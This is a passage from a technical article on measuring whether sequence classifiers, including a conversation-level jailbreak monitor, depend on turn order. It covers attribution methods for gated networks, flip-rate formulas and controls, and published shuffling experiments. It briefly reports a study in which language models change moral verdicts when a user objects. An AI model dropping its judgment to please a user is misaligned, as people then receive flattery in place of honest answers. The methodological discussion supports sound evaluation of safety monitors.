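*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides the score among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each share among the units below, until it reaches the input. Gates complicate this because they multiply the content they control, and it is not obvious how to divide a product's share between its two factors. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues defend a rule that gives the whole share to the content, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not information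 themselves.

That assumption fails for the model in which an apology closes the forget gate. In N,T,A the final score is 0.1, and this rule assigns all of it to the threat. The apology gets zero because it wrote nothing into the cell, even though removing it would raise the score to 1 and change the label. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives another reason to doubt the assumption. It shows how an LSTM can implement a simple form of self-attention by using its output gate as the query, in which case the gate carries content.

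*Contextual decomposition* works during the LSTM's forward pass. It splits every internal value, and therefore the final score, into a part that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part that comes from everything else. To do this, it approximates the nonlinear functions by sums.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared these methods on two small tasks for which the correct attribution is known. An LSTM with a single hidden unit read a series of numbers, two of which were marked as relevant by their place in the input vector. In one task it had to add the two numbers, and in the other it had to subtract the later one from the earlier one. Addition doesn't depend on order, but subtraction does. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on each task and measured how well the attributions correlated with the two numbers:

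| Method | Addition, earlier number | Addition, later number | Subtraction, earlier number | Subtraction, later number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.98 | −0.99 |
| LRP, nothing to the gates | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.99 | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
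| LRP, half to the gates | +0.29 | +0.51 | +0.08 | −0.29 |

For occlusion, Arras and colleagues replaced each input in turn with zero. Occlusion and contextual decomposition were both almost perfect on the task where order does not matter, but unreliable on subtraction, where it does. For subtraction, occlusion gave the two relevant numbers only 25% of the total attribution. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the network had never encountered a series with one relevant number missing, and that contextual decomposition failed because it handles saturated gates badly.

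A test on real text would not have revealed this weakness. When the same researchers tested methods by removing the words each ranked as most important in film-review sentences, contextual decomposition did nearly as well as the best methods. Most of that task can be done without word order, as the results for order-invariant networks in the previous section showed. A developer who validates an attribution method on sentiment data and then applies it to escalating conversations could be relying on it in the conditions where it fails.

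A correct attribution map doesn't show by itself that the network used order. A network that subtracts the second number from the first gives 0.8 and 0.6 attributions of +0.8 and −0.6. A network that adds its inputs produces the same map for 0.8 and −0.6. The two networks can be told apart only by swapping the numbers, which reverses the sign of each number's attribution in the subtracting network but leaves it unchanged in the adding network.

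Hao's results are less favourable to LRP. He applied LRP, occlusion and three gradient methods to his hand-built networks, and each method produced at least some wrong heatmaps. For example, a network that detects an *a* anywhere before a *b* still detects the pattern in *aacb* when either *a* is removed, so occlusion can miss both. LRP sometimes returned a heatmap of zeros because the network had rounded small values to zero. His networks are more sharply saturated than most trained ones, so these failures may be rarer in practice. Still, passing the subtraction test is evidently not enough, and Arras and colleagues themselves describe it as only a necessary condition.

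### Gates in newer models

Gates are common again in models that keep a state of fixed size instead of attending to the whole text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) traces the development from a vector state with a GRU-like gate to *gated linear attention*, whose state is a matrix. In its simplest form, each step is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where the decay gate α plays the part of the forget gate, v is the content and k is a key under which the model stores it. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that this family, which includes state-space models such as Mamba-2, in effect fits a regression to the past with geometrically shrinking weights on older items. The products of forget gates have therefore survived the change of architecture.

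The decay can still be constant. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) studies a simplified Mamba-like model with one gating parameter λ for all inputs. At each step, the model multiplies a past item's influence by exp(−e^λ), which is about 0.87 when λ = −2. As in the constant-gate GRU, a plot of the gate over time would be flat even though every item's position affects the output. The forget gate in *TRA* (2025) varies with the input, but it is explicitly meant to create a recency bias, and values close to 1 make the model treat all time steps alike.

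That last reading is not safe for models that use the *delta rule*, which corrects stored content as well as letting it fade. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains the distinction: decay alone sets how much old content remains, without checking what the state already holds under the current key. The version of Gated DeltaNet in *SPARE* (2026) is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ,

where β is the strength of the write. Suppose that α is 1 throughout, β is 0.5, and the threat and the apology have the same key of length 1 and contents of +1 and −1. Starting from zero, the value stored under that key is −0.25 if the apology comes last and +0.25 if the threat does. If their keys are perpendicular, the two writes don't interfere and the state is the same in either order. The gate values are identical in both cases. A decay gate fixed at 1 therefore no longer implies an order-invariant sum,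 and whether order matters depends on keys that the gate plot omits.

More recent designs split these functions among more gates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet-2 as having separate gates for decay, erasing old content and writing new content, each with its own value for every channel. This makes each gate's role clearer, but "the model forgot the threat" could now refer to the decay gate or the erase gate.

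*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports how such gates behave when models copy long texts. Models with one decay value for each attention head learned to retain information for a long time. In models with a separate value for each channel, the gates split into two sharply distinct groups, and a substantial share of the channels lost their contents almost immediately. These models also copied less accurately. Switching off the decay by fixing it at 1, without retraining, made them less accurate still, but had practically no effect on the models with one value per head. The rest of the network in the models with separate values had evidently come to depend on the decay, and one could not have seen this from the gate statistics alone.

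## How a flip rate is measured

Shuffling tests use only the model's output, so they avoid the difficulty of interpreting weights and gates. A developer reorders the turns of a conversation, runs the classifier again and checks whether the label has changed. The flip rate is the share of conversations whose label changes. It depends on how the developer reorders the turns, how long the conversations are and how close their scores are to the decision threshold, so it means little without those details.

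### The formula

Take N conversations and draw K reorderings of each. Let dᵢₖ be 1 if the model's label for the k-th reordering of conversation i differs from its label for the original, and 0 if the two labels agree. The flip rate of one conversation is

rᵢ = (dᵢ₁ + … + dᵢ_K) / K,

and the flip rate of the model on the whole set is

F = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N.

The formula compares the model's predictions only with each other, so it needs no correct labels. A high flip rate is not necessarily a fault. In the running example, the conversation N,T,A has five other orderings, and in three of them the apology comes before the threat. A perfect classifier changes its label for those three, so its flip rate on this conversation is 60%.

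Some researchers count a conversation or question as flipped if any of its reorderings changes the answer. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) uses this stricter rule for multiple-choice questions with reordered options, as do Ok, Park and Lee (2026) in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. Under this rule, the rate rises with the number of reorderings. If each reordering had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, the averaged flip rate would be 10% however many reorderings were tried, but the stricter rate would be 10% with one reordering and 65% with ten. Two papers can therefore report very different flip rates for the same behaviour.

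### What accuracy, AUROC and score changes miss

Suppose a classifier with two labels reads 1,000 conversations, each in its original order and in one shuffled order. Shuffling turns 120 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. The flip rate is 220/1,000, or 22%, but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, because the two kinds of change nearly cancel.

Accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate, since an answer has to change before it can become right or wrong. A large loss of accuracy therefore guarantees many flips, but a small loss can occur with few or many, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this cancellation when they compressed language models. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right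 and wrong. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20% to 40% to their counts. Such changes can't occur with two labels, but with more than two, researchers have to say whether they include them.

A second problem with measuring accuracy on shuffled conversations is that shuffling may change the correct label. If a developer turns N,T,A into N,A,T and keeps the old label, a perfect classifier's correct answer is counted as an error.

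AUROC (called AUC in the account of RETAIN) depends only on how the model ranks the conversations. If shuffling halved every jailbreak probability, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise almost no alarms. Shuffling can also lower the AUROC without changing any predicted label, by rearranging the scores of conversations that all stay below the threshold.

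The average absolute change in the model's score is the most sensitive of these measures. It registers changes that don't alter the label, and in a deterministic model any change larger than rounding error disproves order invariance. But it doesn't show how many decisions change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares language models with altered copies of themselves and finds that the number of changed decisions grows with the divergence between their output probabilities, at a rate that varies between bodies of text. A developer therefore can't use a formula derived from other data to convert a score change into a flip rate.

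The absolute value matters because increases and decreases in the score cancel in a signed average. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, measured how much shuffling raised a dialogue model's average perplexity on the real next reply. This measure suits a system that generates text and has no label to flip, but a small average increase could hide large changes in both directions.

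### Short conversations

A random shuffle sometimes returns the original order. For n distinct turns there are n! equally likely orderings, so this happens with probability 1/n!, and in those cases a deterministic model cannot change its label. If F* is the flip rate among orderings that really differ from the original, the measured rate is

F = (1 − 1/n!) · F*.

The correction is large for very short conversations and soon becomes negligible:

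| Number of turns | Chance of drawing the original order | F* when the measured rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 60% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 36% |
| 4 | 1/24 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 1/120 | 30.3% |

A measured flip rate of 30% on two-turn conversations thus means that 60% of actual swaps change the label. Repeated turns make a shuffle more likely to leave the text unchanged. If two of three turns are "OK", the chance is one in three.

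Counting shuffles that return the original order can also create a false trend. Suppose 40% of real reorderings flip the label whatever the length of the conversation. The measured flip rate would then be 20% for two-turn conversations and 40% for ten-turn ones, and the model would seem to depend more on order in longer conversations. Drawing only from the orderings that differ from the original removes this error. For conversations of up to four turns, which have at most 23 other orderings, a developer can run them all.

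### Conversations near the threshold

A label flips only when the score crosses the threshold. If a reordering lowers the score by 0.05, a conversation at 0.52 loses its alarm and one at 0.95 keeps it, even though order affected both scores equally.

The flip rate therefore depends partly on how many conversations lie close to the threshold. If every reordering moved the score by 0.05, up or down with equal probability, about 5% of the labels would flip in a dataset with 10% of its conversations within 0.05 of the threshold. In a dataset with 40% of its conversations in that range, about 20% would flip, even though the model responds to order equally strongly in both datasets.

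Experiments on other kinds of change confirm that uncertain answers flip most often. Ok and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options before any reordering. Smaller gaps predicted which answers would later change, with a median AUC of 0.85. Dutta and colleagues also found that answers with small gaps flip more often under compression, which helps explain why the flips in their study cancelled out. Wrong answers are usually fewer than right ones, but they tend to have smaller gaps, so a larger share of them changes.

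Cases where a model is confident can contribute much of the total effect, even when uncertain cases are easier to change. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether language models change a moral verdict when the user disagrees. One mildly worded objection had an effect about 40 points larger on cases where a model's own repeated answers were divided than on cases where they were unanimous. But most cases were unanimous, and for the three models that this objection moved most, those cases accounted for about half of the total effect. Reporting the flip rate separately for several ranges of the original score shows both the larger effect on uncertain cases and the contribution of confident ones.

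### A noise floor

The labels of some conversations near the threshold would flip after almost any change to the text. To find out how many, a developer can make edits that keep both the meaning and the order of the turns, and measure the flip rate in the same way. If these edits flip 6% of the labels and reordering flips 22%, the noise floor is 6% and reordering flips 16 percentage points more.

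*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes edits that would suit this purpose:

- Misspell 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words, but never "not", "no", "never" or "without", so that no sentence reverses its meaning.
- Add a sentence that has nothing to do with the question.
- Remove the capital letters and punctuation.

*perturber* (2026) uses small accidental changes of this kind, and a separate language model judged the displayed examples to be equivalent in meaning. Swapping easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, but changed about fifty of each model's answers. *LexFlip* (2026), a test for changes in legal meaning, acknowledges that such an edit isolates the intended variable only when there is a meaning-preserving paraphrase to compare it with, and lists the lack of one among its limitations.

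The comparison is fairest when the harmless edits change about as much of the input as the reordering does. Misspelling one word in a twenty-turn conversation disturbs the input much less than moving nineteen turns, so it sets the baseline flip rate too low.

Language models behind a commercial service need another control, since they may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Ok and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to three such models in four orderings, and asked one ordering a second time:

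| Model | Answer changes across four orderings | Same ordering asked twice | Two different orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Repeating the same prompt changes 16.8% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, about four-fifths of the 21.0% that change with a new ordering. The first column alone, which doesn't account for this variation, suggests that order has a large effect on the model's answers. For the other two models, reordering has no clear effect beyond that of repeating the prompt. The first column also can't be compared directly with the others, because each question has four chances to produce a different answer in that column and two in the others.

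Huang and Zhang replayed every conversation with the user's objection and, as a control, without it. Their measure is the first flip rate minus the second. The same subtraction works for reordering, as long as the developer applies both treatments to the same conversations.

### Which shuffle, and for which question

Researchers use the word "shuffling" for experiments that answer different questions:

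| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the test conversations only | Does the output of this trained model depend on order? |
| Train and test on shuffled conversations | How well can a model of this kind predict the labels without the order? |
| Reverse the test conversations | Does the model respond to the direction of the conversation? |
| Swap two neighbouring turns | Which local changes of order affect the label? |
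| Shuffle in blocks | Does the model respond to order within short stretches, or to the order of the stretches? |
| Shuffle everything except the last turn | Does the order of the earlier turns matter when the ending stays the same? |
| Train an order-invariant model on the same turns | How much can a model predict from the turns as an unordered collection? |

The most important difference is between the first two designs. Shuffling at test time leaves the trained model unchanged, so the result is evidence about that model. Retraining produces a new model that has never seen the original order, and its accuracy indicates how much information about the label remains in the data when the order of the turns is removed.

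The two results can differ widely. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on ordinary conversations and 70% accurate on shuffled ones, while a copy trained on shuffled conversations reaches 89%. The first model's decisions are sensitive to order, but the labels are almost as predictable without it. A developer who saw only the drop to 70% might wrongly conclude that the task requires order.

Each result also limits the other. If the original model is 90% accurate and has a flip rate of 2%, it must be at least 88% accurate on the shuffled conversations, judged by the original labels. If the retrained copy reaches only 80%, the retraining must have gone badly. The missing order can't be the reason, because the original model does better without it.

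Ghosal and colleagues ran both designs on their recurrent models of dialogue and added a third, in which they shuffled the training conversations but not the test ones. The third design tests whether what a model learns from shuffled conversations carries over to ordered ones. The three designs give different scores, so researchers have to report which sets they shuffled.

Shuffling a sequence can leave clues to its original order. Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers of event sequences, such as bank transactions and hospital measurements, in *EBES*. When they shuffled the events at test time, each event kept its timestamp, so a model that reads timestamps could in principle still work out the original order. When they retrained the models, they removed the timestamps. They also filled in missing measurements before shuffling, which is necessary when the filling method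 copies an earlier value forward. Conversations contain similar clues, such as turn numbers or the phrase "as I said above".

The developer should also trim a conversation before shuffling it. The jailbreak monitor of Hu and colleagues, for example, keeps only the latest 24 turns. Shuffling a 30-turn conversation before this step would change which turns the monitor reads, and any flip might then come from the change in content rather than the change in order.

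Retraining on shuffled data can also help a model by giving it more varied examples, as Osin and colleagues suggest for some of their datasets. An order-invariant model avoids that complication. Theirs is a small network that reads only an aggregate of all the events. Its flip rate is zero by construction, so any flips must come from a mistake in the pipeline. But it differs from the original model in design as well as in access to order, and either difference could cause a gap between the two. Retraining the original model keeps the design constant, which is a good reason to run both.

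### Partial reorderings

Reversal needs no random draws and keeps every turn next to its old neighbours. But it is only one reordering, and a model that is sensitive to order can still give the reversed sequence the same label. For example, a classifier that checks only whether the threat and the apology are adjacent gives N,T,A and its reversal A,T,N the same label, but gives T,N,A a different one.

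Swapping adjacent turns is more precise. In N,T,A, swapping the first two turns doesn't change the correct label, but swapping the last two does. A conversation of n turns has only n − 1 such swaps, so a developer can test them all and see which ones change the model's label. However, a single swap can't reverse the order of turns that are further apart. In T,N,N,A, no single swap moves the apology ahead of the threat, so even a perfect classifier would give the same label after every swap.

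"Block shuffle" can mean rearranging whole blocks, which preserves the order inside them, so larger blocks disturb the conversation less. It can also mean shuffling inside each block, in which case larger blocks disturb it more. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, describe larger blocks as more disruptive, which fits the second meaning better. They used adjacent swaps and blocks of two and four on conversations with an assistant, and their outcome was a score for how consistently a dialogue carries its topics forward, not a label. Their swaps moved each question together with its answer, which is useful because separating the two creates mismatched exchanges as well as a new order. They tested that mismatch separately by shuffling only the questions.

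Osin and colleagues kept the last event in place when they shuffled sequences at test time, because some of their models base the prediction on the final state. The last-turn rule from the first section therefore correctly gets a flip rate of zero, since it ignores the order of everything before the ending. But fixing the last event can also hide real use of order. When the apology stays at the end of N,T,A, the only other ordering is T,N,A, which has the same correct label, so a perfect classifier also gets zero. Fixing the last turn also means that short conversations need a larger version of the earlier correction, because only n − 1 turns move. For three-turn conversations, half of the shuffles change nothing.

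### Reporting the result

Reorderings of the same conversation give correlated results, since a conversation near the threshold may flip under nearly all of them and a clear case under none. Suppose a study uses 200 conversations with 50 reorderings each and finds a flip rate of 22%. Treating the 10,000 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.8 points. If each conversation either always flips or never does, the study effectively has 200 observations, and the interval is about ±5.7 points. In that case, extra reorderings would not narrow the interval, so the money is better spent on more conversations.

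A bootstrap over conversations gives an interval for the flip rate without assuming how strongly reorderings of the same conversation agree. The developer draws 200 conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the reorderings of each one, computes the flip rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) applies the method to predicting turn endings in Turkish speech. Its test data contain 15,522 decision points but only six recordings, and each of the 2,000 bootstrap samples consists of whole recordings. To compare two systems, the paper scores both on the same samples. The same pairing would suit a comparison between reordering and harmless edits. Designs that involve retraining also need repeated training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ.

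One overall rate can also conceal where the flips occur. The 1,000 conversations from the earlier example might consist of 200 jailbreaks and 800 safe conversations, with these alarms before and after shuffling:

| Class | Alarms before | Alarms lost | Alarms gained | Alarms after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (200) | 160 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 45% |
| Safe (800) | 160 | 90 | 40 | 110 | 16% |

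These are the same 120 changes for the worse and 100 for the better. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 78%, but the share of jailbreaks that the monitor catches falls from 80% to 45%. Neither the overall flip rate nor the accuracy shows that most flips in both classes remove an alarm.

Flip rates also differ between right and wrong first answers. Here 15% of the right answers change and 50% of the wrong ones do. *Are You Sure?* (2023), a study of language models whose answers a user questions, reports the two rates separately, along with the change in accuracy.

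A table of flip rates should give a separate rate for each class at each length, because class and length are often correlated. Jailbreaks in the *DeepContext* test set, for instance, tend to be longer than benign conversations, so a higher flip rate for jailbreaks could be due to their length alone. Comparing the two classes at the same length would show whether it is.

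## What shuffling experiments have found

Researchers have shuffled the turns of conversations, the words of sentences, the events in medical and bank records, and short pieces of sensor signals. The effects range from none to the loss of most of a model's accuracy. The studies mostly report changes in accuracy, F1, AUROC or perplexity instead of flip rates. A loss of accuracy sets a lower limit on the flip rate, but the other three measures can't be converted into a flip rate.

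### Models that write replies

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 tested dialogue systems that write the next reply. These systems produce no class label that shuffling could change, and they were very small by today's standards.

Sankar and colleagues trained two LSTMs, one of them with attention, and a two-layer transformer on four sets of conversations. They shuffled the conversation history at test time only and measured how far the perplexity of the real next reply rose:

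| Conversations | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, everyday topics | 32.90 to 36.25 (+10%) | 29.65 to 32.19 (+9%) | 28.73 to 29.55 (+3%) |
| Persona Chat, small talk | 43.24 to 49.53 (+15%) | 42.90 to 49.60 (+16%) | 40.78 to 42.00 (+3%) |
| MutualFriends, finding a shared friend | 14.17 to 15.59 (+10%) | 10.60 to 11.84 (+12%) | 10.63 to 11.69 (+10%) |
| bAbI, synthetic restaurant bookings | 1.28 to 44.89 (35 times) | 1.06 to 42.27 (40 times) | 1.07 to 1.45 (+36%) |

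They report the rises in perplexity in points and conclude that the models are rarely sensitive to most changes, and transformers least of all. Points are misleading because perplexity can't go below 1 and the datasets start from very different levels. The transformer's perplexity rises by 0.38 points on the restaurant bookings and by 0.82 on DailyDialog, but the first is a 36% increase and the second only 3%. On MutualFriends, the transformer is about as sensitive as the LSTMs. The LSTMs' very large rise on the bookings probably reflects how predictable those conversations are, since the stage a booking has reached almost determines the next line.

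A rise in perplexity also doesn't measure how much useful information the order carried. On Persona Chat, shuffling the history raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 6.29 and reversing it raised it by 13.11, but deleting everything except the last utterance raised it by only 3.27. The model did better with only the last utterance than with the whole history in the wrong order. Deleting the last utterance raised perplexity by 6.10, about as much as shuffling did, so part of the effect of shuffling may come from moving that utterance away from the end.

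Sankar and colleagues suggest that recurrent models may capture the dynamics of a conversation better than transformers, because reordering the turns affects them more. But on DailyDialog and Persona Chat, the transformer predicted the replies best, even though reordering affected it least.

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) trained six models on DailyDialog twice, once with the turns in order and once with the turns shuffled. They then froze the models and trained small classifiers to perform eight other tasks from the models' internal states. Averaged over the tasks, ordered training never gave an advantage of more than 2 points, and one model did slightly better after shuffled training. Saleh and colleagues conclude that such models do not properly use the turn-taking structure of dialogue.

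The averages hide two tasks with opposite results. One is to classify the sentiment of a turn, and the other is to name the topic of a whole conversation:

| Model | Sentiment, ordered training | Sentiment, shuffled training | Topic, ordered training | Topic, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent | 62.5% | 57.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Small recurrent with attention | 64.7% | 57.9% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
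| Small transformer | 57.4% | 53.5% | 55.4% | 63.8% |
| Large recurrent | 67.8% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Large recurrent with attention | 70.4% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 65.4% |
| Large transformer | 58.8% | 56.3% | 64.1% | 64.2% |

Ordered training helped with sentiment in all six models and never helped with topic. This makes sense, because the words alone usually identify a topic, while the sentiment of a turn may depend on what it answers. The pattern is only suggestive, since some consistent patterns will appear by chance across eight tasks. Two of the other tasks use single questions or commands as input, so they have no order of turns to learn from, and including them pulls the average gap towards zero.

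Saleh and colleagues also describe the average difference in perplexity as minor and less than 2 points, but the six differences in their tables average 2.15. For the large recurrent model with attention, shuffled training raised perplexity by 19%, from 16.5 to 19.6. All of these tests used conversations in their original order, so they measure what a model learns from shuffled data, not whether reordering the turns changes a trained model's output.

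### Classifiers that label each turn

Ghosal and colleagues come closer to the question, because their models return labels. The one they shuffled is a bidirectional LSTM that reads the vectors of all the turns and labels every turn in the conversation. They give weighted F1 scores for six sets of labels, and the last column below comes from a simpler network that reads each turn alone:

| Labels | Original order | Shuffled in training only | Shuffled in testing only | Shuffled in both | Each turn alone |
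|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 61.74 | 59.74 | 57.63 | 59.82 | 52.04 |
| Emotion (DailyDialog) | 52.77 | 52.29 | 48.35 | 52.17 | 49.36 |
| Dialogue act (DailyDialog) | 84.62 | 81.82 | 76.65 | 81.84 | 80.71 |
| Intent (MultiWOZ) | 96.14 | 91.34 | 67.91 | 90.78 | 84.30 |
| Persuader's strategy | 69.26 | 68.06 | 65.30 | 66.32 | 67.15 |
| Strategy of the person persuaded | 61.18 | 59.27 | 55.07 | 58.46 | 58.00 |

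Shuffling only the test conversations lowers scores the most on every task. On five of the six tasks, the model then scores lower than the network that has no context. The drop is by far the largest on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, where it is 28 points. But a model trained on shuffled MultiWOZ conversations scores 90.78 on other shuffled ones, so most of that drop occurs because the first model was trained on conversations in their original order, rather than because the task depends on order.

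Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the model had learned to rely on neighbouring turns. Ghosal and colleagues trained the model on full conversations, then at test time removed the five turns before and the five turns after the one it had to label, keeping the remaining turns in order. The F1 score for intents fell to 71.09, close to the 67.91 after shuffling. For emotions in IEMOCAP, the two scores were practically identical, at 57.64 and 57.63. When they instead kept only those ten neighbours, the model scored 95.81 on intents, compared with 96.22 for the full conversation.

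So a random shuffle may lower performance mainly by separating a turn from its neighbours. A model could perform worse for that reason without representing which of two events came first. Reversing the conversations would have tested direction more cleanly, because it keeps neighbours together. The deletions give some evidence about direction. For dialogue acts, such as asking or informing, removing the five earlier turns lowered the macro F1 score (which counts all classes equally) from 79.46 to 63.24, while removing the five later ones lowered it only to 77.44.

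After shuffling all the data, Ghosal and colleagues also trained the network to predict each turn's original position along with its label. This didn't consistently improve the scores. The score for the persuader's strategy rose from 66.32 to 67.60, but the score for emotions in DailyDialog fell from 52.17 to 49.16, slightly below that of the network without context. The other four scores changed by less than 0.6 points.

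### Flip rates for shuffled words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled words instead of turns, but their design yields actual flip rates. They tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three pretrained transformers, on six tasks with two labels each. They kept only the examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers from each class, and shuffled one sentence in each example until it differed from the original. Since every answer started out right, every wrong answer after shuffling is a flip. Subtracting their accuracies from 100% gives these rates:

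| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 49.3% | 43.6% | 28.3% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 24.3% | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 16.8% | 11.0% | 13.1% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 16.1% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 16.0% | 9.4% | 2.2% |
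| Does a passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 10.6% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The rates for single words and groups of three are averages over three classifiers and ten random shuffles. They exclude examples that the classifiers got wrong before shuffling. Classifiers tend to be less certain about those examples, so the flip rate over all examples is probably higher.

The 49.3% flip rate for grammar is close to the ideal of 50%, though it resembles random guessing. Half of the test sentences are already ungrammatical and should keep their label when shuffled. If all the flips occurred among the grammatical sentences, the classifiers rejected 98.6% of those after shuffling.

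Pham and colleagues argue that on the four tasks with pairs of texts, a model that understood language would also reject a scrambled sentence, for example by answering "not duplicate". The flip rate should then again be about 50%, but the models' rates are between 11% and 24%. Their standard is less convincing for film reviews, where they expect a good model's accuracy to fall to chance. A person could usually still recognise an enthusiastic review as positive with its words in random order, so a low flip rate on reviews is not clearly a failing.

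Swapping two nouns is the harder test, because the sentence stays grammatical but its meaning often changes. The classifiers for duplicate questions kept 86.9% of their correct answers when two nouns, such as "marijuana" and "cancer", were swapped.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether explanations change with word order. They used LIME, which hides random sets of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the predicted label. On four of the six tasks, the average size of the contributions barely changed after shuffling (by 0.008, compared with 0.036 on the grammar task). They infer that the meaning of each word to the classifier had become much less dependent on its context. But they drew these examples from those the classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions. Since order had no effect on the label in these cases, it was likely to have little effect on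 the explanation too.

Word order was of some use in these tasks. RoBERTa models trained to be more sensitive to it did better on every task tested except film reviews.

### Bank records, hospital records and sensors

The comparison of event-sequence classifiers by Osin and colleagues has the widest range of data, with nine models and ten datasets. It reports relative changes in accuracy or AUROC and no flip rates. For the GRU, it includes both shuffling at test time and retraining:

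| Dataset and label | Original score | Shuffled at test time | Retrained without timestamps, in order | Retrained without timestamps, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBD, bank clients' purchases | 0.827 | −0.10% | −0.89% | −0.96% |
| Retail, customer's age group | 0.543 | −2.25% | 0.00% | +0.50% |
| Age, bank client's age group | 0.626 | −1.15% | −0.44% | +0.62% |
| Taobao, purchase | 0.713 | −0.67% | −3.85% | −1.54% |
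| BPI17, accepted loan offer | 0.754 | −4.46% | 0.00% | −0.45% |
| PhysioNet 2012, patient's death | 0.846 | −1.49% | 0.00% | −0.22% |
| MIMIC-III, patient's death | 0.901 | −4.24% | −0.27% | −1.25% |
| Pendulum, air resistance | 0.683 | −76.09% | −59.43% | −63.87% |
| ArabicDigits, digit | 0.975 | −46.88% | +0.04% | −1.28% |
| ElectricDevices, type of device | 0.741 | −69.46% | 0.00% | −16.00% |

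The score is accuracy for Retail, Age and the last three datasets, and AUROC for the others. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, so a given percentage loss in AUROC is more serious than it looks.

The last three datasets consist of regular sensor signals and a simulated pendulum. On these, shuffling at test time lowered the GRU's accuracy by 46 to 52 points, so it must have changed at least that percentage of the predicted labels. On the records of customers, loans and patients, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Osin and colleagues conclude that order matters less in real event records than one might expect.

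The two designs give very different results on ArabicDigits. A GRU trained on the original order loses almost half its accuracy when tested on a different order, but a GRU trained without ever seeing the original order is only 1.28% worse. Osin and colleagues count this dataset among those with a clear drop, but 1.28% seems too small to call clear.

It also shows why an order-invariant network is a poor substitute for retraining. On ArabicDigits, the simple network, which reads only an aggregate of the events, reaches an accuracy of 0.760, compared with 0.975 for the GRU. Nearly all of this 21.5-point gap comes from other differences between the two networks, not from order, because the GRU still reaches about 0.963 when retrained on shuffled data, where it has no access to order either.

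On Pendulum, most of the loss after retraining comes from removing the timestamps. Removing them while keeping the order causes a loss of 59.43%, and shuffling the events as well raises it only to 63.87%. The transformer is 65.8% accurate on the same dataset, and shuffling at test time doesn't change its accuracy. The tuning procedure evidently gave it no position vectors, so it can't be affected by where the events are placed. But the events keep their timestamps during the shuffle, and the transformer can presumably still work out the order from those, so the test could be missing a strong dependence on time.

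### Predicting emergency admissions

In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the primary-care records of 570,125 British patients aged 65 or over to predict emergency admission to hospital within a year. The network treats each record as a graph of events and weights the link between two events by exp(−γt), where t is the time between them and the network learns γ during training.

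They then shuffled the events of each of about 63,000 test patients 50 times, keeping the same set of medical codes, and ran the trained network on the shuffled records. AUROC, accuracy and precision all fell, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The text gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and it does not report how often shuffling changed the predicted class.

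Recall, the share of actual admissions that the model flags, went up. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the network gives too little weight to old events. British doctors often record a chronic illness fully at diagnosis and don't code it again at every visit, so an important condition may appear only once, years back in the record, and shuffling would sometimes move it to a more recent position. This is plausible, but there is also a simpler explanation. If recall rises while precision falls, the model must be flagging more patients overall, and anything that raises its risk scores would have that effect.

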